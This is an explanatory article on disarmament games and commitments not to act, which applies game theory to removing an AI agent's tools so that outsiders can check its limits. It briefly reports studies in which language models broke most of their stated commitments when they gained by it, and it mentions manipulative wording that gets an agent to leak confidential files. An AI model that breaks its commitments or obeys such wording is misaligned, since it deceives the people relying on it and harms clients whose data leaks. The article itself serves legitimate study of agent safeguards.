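# Disarmament commitments and verifiable limits on what an AI agent can do

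## What is a commitment not to act?

A commitment not to act is a binding promise not to take an action that would otherwise be available. For example, a state might commit not to deploy a kind of missile, or a company might commit not to sue a competitor over a patent. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, covers both cases with the same tools. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) use the word "disarmament" for all such commitments, even when no weapons are involved. A player disarms by committing not to play certain actions, which removes them from its action set, the set of all actions available to it at a given moment.

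Commitments not to act have become a practical matter for people who run AI agents, which are programs that can send messages, spend money or change files on someone's behalf. A company running such an agent may want to give up some of the agent's abilities, and may want outsiders to know that it has.

### Games and the prisoner's dilemma

A game is any situation in which two or more players each choose an action, and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. The players may be people, firms, states or programs. Game theorists assign each outcome a number for each player, called the player's payoff, which is higher the more the player likes that outcome.

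The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If one confesses while the other keeps silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Keeping silent counts as cooperating (with the other prisoner, not with the prosecutor) and confessing counts as defecting. Deng and Conitzer give the game these payoffs, with Row's number first in each cell and Column's second:

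| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, so cooperating is a strictly dominated action, meaning that another action is better for the player whatever the others do. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for Column. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

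Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. (A strategy is a player's plan for choosing, which here can be just "defect".) *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) argues for treating equilibria as predictions. If all the players expected a combination that was not an equilibrium, at least one would have a reason to depart from it, so they could not all keep believing in it.

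Both players would be better off if they both gave up "defect", but neither wants to do it alone. If Row gives it up, Column still defects, preferring 4 to 3, and Row's payoff drops from 1 to 0. As Deng and Conitzer point out, Row can foresee this and so keeps the option. Giving up an action can therefore be a mistake even when both players would be glad to see it gone. Deng and Conitzer's disarmament games, in which players take turns giving up actions, are one attempt to solve this problem.

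### Gaining by having fewer choices

A player can gain by losing an option when other people are involved, because they act on what they expect the player to do, and those expectations depend on what the player is able to do. Someone choosing alone usually gains nothing from losing an option, since they can ignore the ones they don't want, as a diner can ignore extra dishes on a menu.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, put this as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and the seller knows it, so the seller has no reason to believe the buyer when he says he won't pay more than $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him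 $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer benefits even though the bet only made higher prices worse for him and improved none of his options.

A commitment is weaker than it looks if someone can quietly cancel it. Schelling noted that the seller could find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet called off.

He had the idea early. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a one-page memoir from 1993, recalled hitting on it in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, "not the book itself". The fullest treatment came from Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which first appeared in 1960 and contains a small game that makes the mechanism easy to follow. Column moves first, Row sees the move and answers it:

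| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays Bottom | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

If Row gives up nothing, Column can predict Row's response to each move. After Left, Row will play Top (2 beats 0) and Column will get 5. After Right, Row will play Bottom (5 beats 1) and Column will get 2. So Column plays Left and Row gets 2. Now suppose Row visibly destroys Top before Column moves. Column can then expect 1 from Left and 2 from Right, so Column plays Right and Row gets 5. No payoff in the table has gone up, so Row gains three points only because Column expects a different response.

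Column has lost three points, and much self-binding in bargaining similarly leaves the other side worse off. But some commitments benefit everyone involved. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go and a prisoner who would gladly keep quiet afterwards. Both would welcome a way to make the prisoner unable to inform, but they may not find one. Another example is the legal "right" of a corporation to be sued. A company that no one could sue would have a hard time borrowing money, because it could not bind itself to repay it.

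### "Will not" and "cannot"

The word "commitment" covers different manoeuvres. A driver who wants another car to give way can remove the option of stopping by going too fast. A claimant can hand the decision to someone with other incentives, such as an insurance company. Or a player can keep the option but arrange a penalty for using it, as the house buyer did. Schelling groups these together, which makes sense for his purposes because each changes what the other side expects.

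For anyone who has to check a commitment, though, it matters a great deal whether the player can still take the action. A promise ("I will not") leaves the action in the player's action set and relies on something such as a penalty, a reputation or a conscience to keep the player from taking it. A removal ("I cannot") takes the action out of the set. Schelling illustrates the difference with a man who has a bear by the tail. The man could safely let go if the bear could commit itself not to attack, either by incurring a penalty or by extracting its own teeth and claws.

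To stop soldiers from running away, armies have either removed the option of retreat or punished it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes the tale that Cortez removed the option by burning his ships in full view of the Aztecs when he landed in Mexico. The tale may not be accurate history. More often, armies executed deserters, which left retreat possible but not worth the risk.

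Unlike removing an action, penalizing it works only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose that in the Top and Bottom game, Row keeps Top but agrees to a fine of 1 for playing it. After Left, Row would still choose Top, since 2 minus 1 is better than 0. Column knows this and plays Left as before, so Row ends up with 1, which is worse than if it had made no commitment. Only a fine of more than 2 would make Row prefer Bottom after Left.

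Promises have two further weaknesses. First, a promise is useful to the person who makes it because it affects someone else's choice, and Myerson notes that once that choice is past, there is generally no reason to expect the promiser to want to follow through. Second, enforcing a promise takes an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. Schelling cites the postwar arguments over disarmament and inspection to show how hard this can be even for two sides that badly want an agreement. For this reason, he suggests in the earlier essay that two countries that agree not to make military use of an island may have to destroy its usefulness rather than rely on a promise.

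The line between the two is not always sharp. Each player in a chess match could physically grab the other's king at any moment. Myerson uses this example to show that an institution's rules exclude moves that remain feasible in the larger game of life. People analysing a chess match rightly leave king-grabbing out of the action set, but they do so because the players have promised not to do it, not because it is impossible.

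When we say that an action is impossible, we also need to specify for whom. Schelling mentions trucks that carry the sign "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control". Threatening the driver is pointless because the driver cannot open the lock. Somebody at the trucking company presumably can, and the company can still choose whether to give the driver control.

### Agents, operators and verifiers

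All of this applies fairly directly to AI agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. A typical agent is built around a model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Because a model can only write on its own, an agent commonly acts through tools, which are functions that software lets it call, such as sending email or making a payment. The model writes a command in a set format, other software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as text.

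The operator is the company, state or person that runs the agent and sets what it may do. Two operators can start from the same model and give it quite different tools. For this reason, Chan and colleagues distinguish the underlying model from an agent instance, which is the model as set up for a particular user, with its own history, memory and available tools. Any claim about what "the agent" can do is about an instance. To work out an agent's action set, it is natural to start with its tools, though an operator can also remove options in other ways.

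Operators have commercial reasons to limit what their agents can do. Agents are valuable because they can do many things, but this may also make a client hesitate to give one access to its files. It is difficult to make AI systems resist deliberate manipulation, and Chan and colleagues expect that companies could need additional assurances before giving agents economically valuable tasks. Removing an ability can provide more assurance than telling an agent not to use it. An outsider may find wording that gets an agent to forward confidential documents despite its instructions, but this cannot work if the agent has no means of sending anything out.

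Besides clients, a commitment not to act can matter to regulators, rivals and other agents. A regulator might allow an agent into a bank's systems on condition that it cannot move money. A rival might give up an aggressive tactic if it knew that the operator's agent could no longer use a matching one, much as two companies with dangerous patent portfolios might disarm in Deng and Conitzer's example. Agents also increasingly deal with other agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists difficulty making credible commitments among the main risk factors in multi-agent systems, because it can block mutual gains, both between AI systems and between AI systems and people.

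Commitments also have drawbacks. Hammond and colleagues list threats, extortion and mistaken commitments under the same heading, and suggest limits on commitment power as one line of research. A more everyday drawback is that the agent becomes less useful. An agent that cannot write to outsiders, for example, cannot answer a client's supplier. The operator loses that usefulness whether or not anyone believes the ability has been removed, but gains nothing in return unless someone does. A statement alone may not convince anyone. Schelling insists that a commitment takes evidence, since a man can prove that his gun is loaded by showing it, but not by saying so.

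The evidence is for the verifier, the outside party that checks whether a restriction holds. The verifier may be the client, an auditor, a regulator or another company's agent. Chan and colleagues propose certification schemes for making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent instance, including claims about which tools it can access.

For example, suppose an operator supplies an agent that handles a client's correspondence and documents, and tells the client, "Our agent cannot send email outside your company." The operator is claiming that sending such an email is not in the agent's action set, not just that the agent has been told not to send one or has never done so. If the claim is true, the client can give the agent confidential files with less risk of a leak, but the client may discover that it is false only after the files have left the company.

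Whether the operator should make the claim, and whether the client should believe it, depends on when giving up an action makes anyone better off and whether an outsider can check that the agent can no longer take that action.

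## When does giving up actions lead to a better outcome?

Disarming alone does not benefit a player in the prisoner's dilemma, because the other player defects anyway. Deng and Conitzer asked whether players could escape the dilemma by disarming in turns, as states tend to do when neither wants to be vulnerable for long.

### Disarming in turns

A disarmament game has two stages. In the first, the players take turns. On each turn, a player either removes one or more of its actions, keeping at least one, or removes nothing, which ends the stage. In the second, both players choose simultaneously from their remaining actions and receive the payoffs listed in the original payoff table.

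Deng and Conitzer illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma that has a third action, Painful, which is bad for everybody:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row plays Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

At the start, Defect is better for each player than either alternative, whatever the other does. Both defect and get 1.

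Now Row removes Defect. Column still does best by defecting, which earns 4 if Row cooperates and 0.5 if Row plays Painful. Row expects this and plays Painful, which earns 0.5, instead of cooperating, which earns 0. If disarmament stopped here, both players would get 0.5, half of what they got before disarming.

Then Column removes Defect too. Each player now has only Cooperate and Painful, and cooperating is better whichever the other chooses (3 rather than 0 against Cooperate, and 0.1 rather than 0 against Painful). Both cooperate and each get 3.

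Column goes along with the plan because refusing would leave it with 0.5. That depends entirely on Painful, an action neither player would have used at the start. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a Row that has given up Defect can only cooperate, so Column defects and gets 4. Here Row can still respond with Painful. The order in which actions are given up matters, because if the players had started by giving up Painful, they would have been left in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with no way out by this method.

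### When each player will take its turn

A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Deng and Conitzer prove that a sequence of removals can be part of an equilibrium if and only if, at every turn, the security level of the player about to move is no higher than the payoff that player will get at the end.

For one half of the proof, a player whose security level is above its final payoff can end the disarmament immediately and collect the larger amount. For the other half, suppose the security level is never above the final payoff. The other player can then threaten to hold anyone who departs from the plan down to their security level, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that this is possible. Removing a different set of actions from the planned one doesn't help either, because having fewer actions never raises the payoff a player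 can guarantee.

In the three-action example, Row moves first and can guarantee 0.5 by defecting, since the worst reply is Painful. After Row removes an action, Column moves and can also guarantee 0.5 by defecting. After Column removes an action, Row moves again and can guarantee only 0.1, by cooperating. All three values are well below 3, so the sequence holds.

The weakness is that an equilibrium can rest on threats a player would rather not carry out, because neither player has to carry them out while both follow the plan. To hold Row to 0.5 at the start, Column would have to play Painful against Defect and get 0.5 itself instead of 1, which it might well not do. The threat isn't needed in this example, because even if Column defects instead, Row gets 1 by refusing to start and 3 by going ahead. In other games, a sequence might pass the test only because both players believe in a punishment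 that would hurt the punisher.

The model also assumes that both players see every removal and that nobody can undo one. Suppose that Row only pretends to remove Defect, and Column then removes it for real. Column cooperates, Row defects, and the payoffs are 4 for Row and 0 for Column. Faking earns Row one point more than honest disarmament, so a Column that cannot check has good reason to hold back. (How sure Column needs to be is a question in its own right.)

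### The ordinary prisoner's dilemma

If the table contains only Cooperate and Defect, the test fails at the first step. Once Row removes Defect, Column can guarantee itself 4 by defecting, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The same happens with the roles reversed if Column removes Defect first.

Deng and Conitzer get round this by letting players remove part of an action. Instead of giving up Defect altogether, a player accepts a cap on the probability of playing it. If Row defects with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, Row's expected payoff works out as

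3 + *p* − 3*q*

Row gains a little when it defects and loses three times as much when Column defects. Each player will therefore defect as often as its cap allows, but both gain if both caps come down together.

Caps are not enough if the players know when the disarmament will end. The player due to make the last cut gets nothing in return, so they will skip it. The cut before it then becomes the last one, so its player skips it too, and so on back to the first cut. Cooperation unravels in the same way when people play a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. This seems to happen with language models too. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. When the models knew how many rounds there would be, every observed game ended in conflict.

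The remedy is to end the cuts at random, so that no player ever knows that a cut is the last. Each cut multiplies a player's cap by a factor *k* between 0 and 1. After each cut, the process ends with probability δ, and the players play the game under the caps they have reached. Otherwise, they continue cutting.

For this to work, each cut has to pay for itself through the other player's next one. Say both caps stand at *x* and it is Row's turn. Lowering its cap to *kx* costs Row (1 − *k*)*x*. With probability 1 − δ the disarmament goes on and Column makes a cut of the same size, which is worth 3(1 − *k*)*x* to Row. Row breaks even or better if 3(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means

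δ ≤ 2/3

Column is slightly worse placed. It also gives up (1 − *k*)*x*, but Row's next cut starts from the lower cap and is smaller by the factor *k*. Column needs 3*k*(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or

*k* ≥ 1 / (3(1 − δ))

Deng and Conitzer derive the same two conditions by summing over all the points at which the game might stop. If the chance of stopping is 1/2, *k* must be at least 2/3, so no player can safely cut its cap by more than a third at a time. If the chance is 1/10, *k* can be as low as 0.37. If the chance is 2/3, the second condition requires *k* to be 1, which rules out any cut.

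The gains depend heavily on the stopping chance and *k*. With a stopping chance of 1/2 and *k* at 2/3, Row can expect 1.2 and Column 2, compared with 1 each without disarmament. Row gets less than Column because it goes first. With a stopping chance of 1/100 and *k* at 1/2, both can expect more than 2.9. The players do best when the end is uncertain and probably far off.

Partial disarmament is sometimes better for both players than complete disarmament. In a variant where defecting against a cooperator earns 12 instead of 4, capping each player's probability of defecting at one half gives each an expected payoff of 4. Full cooperation would give each only 3, so either player would refuse to disarm further, and they never reach mutual cooperation.

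To cap a probability in practice, Deng and Conitzer suggest tying the action to something random that nobody controls, such as the weather. If a player cannot use an action on cloudy days, and 30% of days are cloudy, its probability is at most 70%. The probability can also be read as a quantity, such as the share of a budget or an arsenal that a player can devote to an action. This reading seems more useful to an inspector, who can count missiles more easily than measure probabilities. Deng and Conitzer returned to the removal of resources in a 2018 paper.

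### Many reachable outcomes, and the trouble of finding a path

Capping works in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. By the folk theorem, players who repeat a game forever can sustain any feasible payoffs above their security levels. Deng and Conitzer prove a counterpart for games played only once. Whenever some combination of strategies would give both players more than their security levels, mixed disarmament (their name for the version with caps) has an equilibrium that gives each player at least as much as that combination would.

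The proof gives a procedure for disarming. On each turn, a player lowers its caps as far as it can without raising the other player's security level above that player's target payoff, so betrayal is never worth more than the agreed result. The full sequence may be infinite, but a finite one comes close to that result, and halving the remaining error takes roughly twice as many rounds.

Two players who could both do better than their security levels can in principle do so by disarming, if they can disarm gradually. But the theorem covers many such outcomes, and the players still have to agree on which one to aim for. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it covers payoffs of 3 for each player and also 3.5 for Row and 1.5 for Column.

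Removing whole actions is harder to plan. Deciding whether any sequence of removals leads from a given game to a desired outcome is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed sequence quickly by calculating a security level at each turn, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case. Finding one means choosing among sets of actions, and a player with 20 actions has more than a million such sets. Deng and Conitzer show that the problem is easy with at most two removals and already NP-complete with three.

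This result concerns the worst case, and a computer can search every possibility in a small game like the three-action example. But the result does mean that negotiators who fail to find a path in a large game cannot conclude that none exists.

### Why nobody may disarm anyway

Economists had already studied similar models, called commitment games, and some of their results are less encouraging. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) considers two players who each choose from a continuous range, such as possible tax rates. Both narrow their own range at the same time, then choose from what remains. The outcomes they can reach are almost always inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other. Narrowing the ranges in several steps does not change this. The players may still do better than they would without commitments.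 For example, two countries competing for taxpayers can keep from cutting their rates as far as they otherwise would.

The apparent contradiction with the folk theorem probably comes from differences between the two models. Bade and colleagues allow only threats that a player would want to carry out, and their theory does not extend to players who randomise among a few actions. Small changes to the set-up can also restore efficiency. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) shows that players of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times can reach an efficient result if they can first rule out some of their strategies. A strategy in that game is a plan for all the rounds, so players have many more strategies to choose from than just Cooperate and Defect.

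All these models also have an equilibrium in which the players do no better than before. In Bade and colleagues' model, each player can commit to the action it would have played anyway. In disarmament games, each player can plan to remove no actions and to stop the process if the other player removes one. That plan is not very sensible in the three-action example, since Column would have to turn down 3 and settle for 0.5 after Row had disarmed. It is sensible with caps in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects no cut in return should not make one.

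Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026), in *Changing the Game*, build a theory of reform on this kind of persistence. They assume that if an old equilibrium survives a change to the game, people stay in it. A fine or subsidy therefore achieves nothing if mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If an outside authority deletes Defect from both action sets, the players can only cooperate. Much of this follows directly from the assumption, which the examples from climate policy and finance illustrate but do not test. Still, the theory fairly describes how a regulator can remove both players' options at once, which two rivals often cannot do. Players might achieve something similar themselves through conditional removals, where each gives up an action only if the other makes the matching commitment, so neither has to go first. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers both conditional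 and one-sided removals.

The old equilibrium can disappear when disarming has a small price. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, give this example:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 3, 3 | 0, 7 |
| Row plays Down | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Right is better for Column whatever Row does, and Row's best answer to Right is Down, so without commitments both get 1. If Column removes Right, Row prefers Up and both get 3. When commitments are free, both can still end up with 1, because Row may commit to Down while Column commits to Right, and neither can then do better by committing differently. If each commitment carries a tiny fee, Column would be paying to commit to an action it would play anyway, so it does better to announce that it will make no commitments. Dutta and Ishii rule out the other ways of getting 1 each by similar steps, and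 only Up and Left remain. They prove that the best outcome is the only one left in certain games where the players mainly need to coordinate, but not in games generally.

An operator dealing with a client is in much the same position as Column here. If the client trusts the agent with more work once it cannot email outsiders, the operator gains by removing that option, even if the client gives up nothing in return. Two rival operators who each hold an aggressive tactic are closer to the prisoners, and may need to disarm in turns, set caps or involve a regulator.

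### Experiments with people

The textbook page *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016) describes the classic experiment on threats, a trucking game that Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss ran in 1960. Women played in pairs, one running an imaginary trucking company called Acme and the other running one called Bolt. Each started with $4 and earned 60 cents per delivery, minus a cent for every second it took. The short road had a one-lane stretch where, if the two trucks met, one had to back up. A company that took the long, winding road instead lost 10 cents a trip.

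In some pairs neither player had a gate to block the road, in others only Acme had one and could shut Bolt out, and in the rest both had gates. Players without gates soon learned to take turns and on average made a profit. With one gate, both players earned less, even Acme, although it did better than Bolt. Players with two gates lost the most money, as their trucks stood facing each other and time passed. *The Face of Bargaining* reports that agreement was also easiest to reach with no gates and hardest with two, and that only players without threats could maximise their payoffs.

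Acme's result shows that an extra action can make its owner poorer. More surprisingly, Bolt did better with no gate against an Acme that had one than it did when both had gates. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving up the weapon unilaterally is a mistake, but here giving up the gate unilaterally would apparently have left Bolt better off. This is uncertain because the experimenters assigned the gates and no player gave one up. A player who visibly tore down her own gate might have provoked a different reaction from one who never had it.

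The trucking experiment is also in tension with the three-action example, where a damaging action, Painful, makes disarmament possible. Painful is useful there because nobody ends up playing it. Players in the trucking game did use their gates, though many pairs learned to manage the conflict as the game went on.

In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues reported a later experiment that more closely resembled gradual disarmament. They gave each of 128 male students a board with 20 tokens, all white side up. On every play, each student could turn any number of them to blue. For half of the pairs, the white sides showed missiles and the blue sides showed factories. A player lost one unit for each token he turned, and his partner gained two. If both players turned all their tokens, each won 20 units. If neither turned any, they won nothing. If one player turned all 20 and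 his partner turned none, he lost 20 units and his partner gained 40.

After 55 plays, both players in 26 of the 64 pairs were turning nearly all their tokens. In 17 pairs they were turning hardly any, and the other 21 pairs fell in between. The same payoffs therefore led some pairs to disarm almost completely and others hardly at all, which fits a theory with several equilibria. Most personality measures did not predict how far a pair would disarm, and apparently neither did political views. One student who actively campaigned for disarmament kept rearming at his partner's expense, and explained that the chance of a large gain was too good to miss.

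He could do that because every play began with a full set of weapons. Pilisuk and colleagues were therefore studying whether people would keep choosing to disarm, whereas disarmament games are about players who can no longer choose to use what they gave up.

### Experiments with language models

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language models, changes the scoring of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers fight over territory. Each year, a power earns points equal to the number of supply centres it holds minus the number of its military units. Units therefore lower a power's score, but a power without any is open to invasion. The paper proves that, on a simplified board with at least six players, everyone disbanding their units in the first year can be an equilibrium in all but very short games, and that earlier disarmament is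 better for everyone. This equilibrium requires players who will act together against anyone who rearms.

The models disarmed but failed to deter aggression. Most of them reduced their forces over the years, and GPT-4 reached the highest joint welfare when it played all seven powers. The researchers then replaced one of the powers with a player that behaved like the others until they were weak, switched to a strategy built for conquest, and disarmed again near the end to collect its points. This single player was able to exploit the rest. The models kept disbanding units beside openly aggressive neighbours and attributing peaceful motives to them. In effect, they had given up Painful as well as Defect. The result is mostly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and each main condition had only five games.

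The more recent *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests whether models keep promises in six one-shot games. Each player had a publicly announced action, saw everyone else's, and then chose in private, with no penalty for doing something different. Frontier models readily broke these promises when they gained by it. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the promises were made on the models' behalf. The researchers expect that models would also break promises they made themselves, which is plausible but a separate question.

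*When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke their commitments over ten rounds, in groups where every player was the same model. A Llama model broke 98% of its commitments on average in a game about sharing a restaurant bill but 10% in a game about overusing a common resource, so a rate measured in one game is a poor guide to the rate in another. In a game about contributing to a common fund, a GPT model's rate fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, which could mean that the model learned to keep its promises or that it learned to promise less.

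In these promise experiments, the models could still take every action they had promised not to take. Removing an action would constrain a model that breaks 98% of its promises as tightly as one that breaks 5%, provided the other players could see that the action was gone.

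## When can giving up actions leave no player worse off?

Deng and Conitzer's theorems show that players can reach a better equilibrium by disarming, but they don't guarantee that players will reach it. Before giving up an action, a player may want the stronger assurance that it won't end up worse off, however the original game would have been played.

### Why a forecast is not enough

Suppose that two states dispute a strip of land. Both have armies on the border, and each can either press its claim or yield:

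| | Column yields | Column presses |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Row presses | 4, 1 | −4, −4 |

Row does better to yield if it expects Column to press, since 1 is better than −4, and to press if it expects Column to yield. The game therefore has one equilibrium in which Row presses and Column yields, and another with the roles reversed. In a third equilibrium, each state presses with probability 2/7 and has an expected payoff of about 1.7. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken.

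Suppose a mediator proposes that both states yield, which gives each a payoff of 2. If they would otherwise have randomised, both gain a little. If Row would have pressed and Column would have yielded, Row gets two points less under the proposal. Whether the proposal is an improvement therefore depends on how the states would otherwise have played.

The states may be unable to agree on what would have happened otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give three reasons. The answer may be unclear. The players may disagree about it, for example because each expects to press while the other yields. And a player may claim to expect its favourite outcome, whatever it really believes, to help it bargain. If both states expect 4, or say they do, no settlement will satisfy both.

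In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way to avoid having to forecast how the players would play. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change to a game a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off however the players would have played the original game, given stated assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another. For instance, an analyst might be confident that two states that would have fought with armies would also clash without them, while having no idea whether they would have fought.

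### Two assumptions about play

*Promises Made, Promises Kept*, by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, applies this idea to disarmament. It uses essentially the same two assumptions as the 2022 paper.

One assumption is that players never play a strictly dominated action and would play the rest of the game the same way if that action did not exist. Removing one such action can make another strictly dominated, so an analyst repeats the step until no strictly dominated actions are left. The result is called the reduced game, and it is the same whatever the order of removal.

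The other is that players treat games of the same structure alike. Two games have the same structure (the technical term is isomorphic) if each player's actions in one can be paired with its actions in the other so that every payoff *u* becomes

*mu* + *b*

where *m* is positive. The numbers *m* and *b* may differ between players, but not between outcomes. The assumption is that in two such games, neither containing dominated actions, players make matching choices.

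The rationale is that the formula changes the numbers without changing any comparison a player might make, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days was warmer. If Row expects a payoff 2 higher from pressing than from yielding in one game, and holds the same beliefs about Column in the other, Row expects a payoff 2*m* higher from pressing there.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the two assumptions are consistent by describing players who would satisfy both. Each player has a book that recommends one action for every possible structure of a reduced game. To play any game, the players reduce it, look up the reduced game in their own books, and take the recommended actions. The recommendations can be good or bad, and the two books can disagree, so the assumptions don't require anyone to play well.

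### When a disarmament is safe

To find out whether a disarmament is a safe Pareto improvement, an analyst reduces the game as it was and the game as it would be afterwards, and compares the two. A lemma in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* states that, under the two assumptions, the change is safe if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- **Simple improvement.** Every outcome of the new reduced game is at least as good for every player as every outcome of the old one. In addition, at least one old outcome is such that every new outcome makes some player strictly better off.
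- **Isomorphism improvement.** The two reduced games have the same structure, and every old outcome turns into one that is at least as good for every player. At least one of them becomes strictly better for somebody.

The prisoner's dilemma with the extra action Painful gives a simple example of a safe improvement. The original game reduces to a single outcome, with payoffs (1, 1). If both players remove Defect, the game reduces to (3, 3), so the joint removal is safe. If only Row removes it, the game reduces to (0.5, 0.5), which leaves both players worse off. These comparisons require no assumption about games of the same structure, because each reduced game leaves the players nothing to choose.

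The border dispute needs the other condition. Suppose that each state can also leave its army at home, and that an armed state facing an unarmed one simply takes what it wants:

| | Column armed, yields | Column armed, presses | Column unarmed, yields | Column unarmed, presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row armed, yields | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Row armed, presses | 4, 1 | −4, −4 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
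| Row unarmed, yields | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 3, 3 | 2.5, 4 |
| Row unarmed, presses | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 4, 2.5 | 0, 0 |

If Column is armed, Row gets −5 without an army and at least −4 with one. If Column is unarmed, Row gets 5 with an army and at most 4 without one. Each of Row's armed actions therefore strictly dominates both unarmed actions. The same is true for Column, so the reduced game is the armed game in the top left corner.

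If both states give up their armies, only the bottom right corner remains. Each payoff *u* in the armed game has become 0.5*u* + 2:

| Armed payoff | Unarmed payoff |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| −4 | 0 |

The game without armies has the same structure, so by assumption the states press or yield exactly as they would have with armies. Every payoff rises except the highest, which stays at 4. A state that yields while the other presses gets 2.5 instead of 1, and if both press, each gets 0 instead of −4. Both states can therefore agree to disarm even if each privately expects to be the one that presses and gets 4.

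Disarmament can leave a player worse off even if each unarmed outcome is at least as good as its armed counterpart. Suppose two unarmed states got 2 each instead of 0 when both pressed. Every payoff would still be at least as high as before, but pressing would be much less dangerous. In the equilibrium where both states randomise, each would press with probability 2/3 instead of 2/7. A Column that would have yielded to an armed Row might now press, and Row would get 2 instead of 4. The condition on structure rules out cases like this, where making a conflict milder makes it more likely.

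Sometimes one player can safely disarm alone. In an example from *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Alice, a contract lawyer, negotiates with Bob, who is not a lawyer. Each makes a high, medium or low demand. Alice can also hide loopholes in the fine print, and Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage but gives up useful flexibility. Alice always does better with loopholes, so Bob insists on a simple contract. If Alice credibly gives up loopholes, Bob can accept a complicated contract, and every outcome improves by one point for both of them. However, the paper's payoff table makes Bob indifferent between the two kinds of contract once the loopholes are gone, so the argument works only if he at least slightly prefers the complicated kind. An AI agent's operator is in Alice's position if a client would otherwise insist on burdensome checks of everything the agent sends.

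### How hard it is to check

Simple improvements are quick to recognise. Isomorphism improvements can take much longer, because someone has to work out whether the actions in the two reduced games can be paired up. The number of possible pairings grows from four when two players have two actions each to about 13 trillion when they have ten each, although good methods don't try them all.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* proves that checking whether a given disarmament is safe is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are identical apart from the names of the points. This is true even when there are only two players and one of them gives up a single action. Computer scientists commonly believe that graph isomorphism is harder than the problems computers can solve quickly at any size, but easier than NP-complete problems. Deciding whether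 a game has any safe disarmament is NP-complete, even if only one player may disarm. The search for a sequence of removals in Deng and Conitzer's model is also NP-complete.

The result about checking is less of an obstacle than the result about searching, because a party that proposes a disarmament can also supply the pairing of actions, and anyone can quickly verify a given pairing by going through the payoffs. The result about searching concerns players who don't yet have a proposal.

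### New goals for delegates, and token games

Oesterheld and Conitzer originally studied players who act through delegates. In their main example, two countries want the same desert for its oil. Each country chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to have an army, and having an army dominates not having one. Each country's parliament delegates the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own.

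If the parliaments only forbade armies, there would be no war when both countries demanded the desert, so the commissions would have much less reason to hold back. The parliaments therefore also instruct their commissions to treat such a clash as if it were war. The commissions now face a game with the same structure as the original, but where they would have gone to war, their demands clash without harming the countries.

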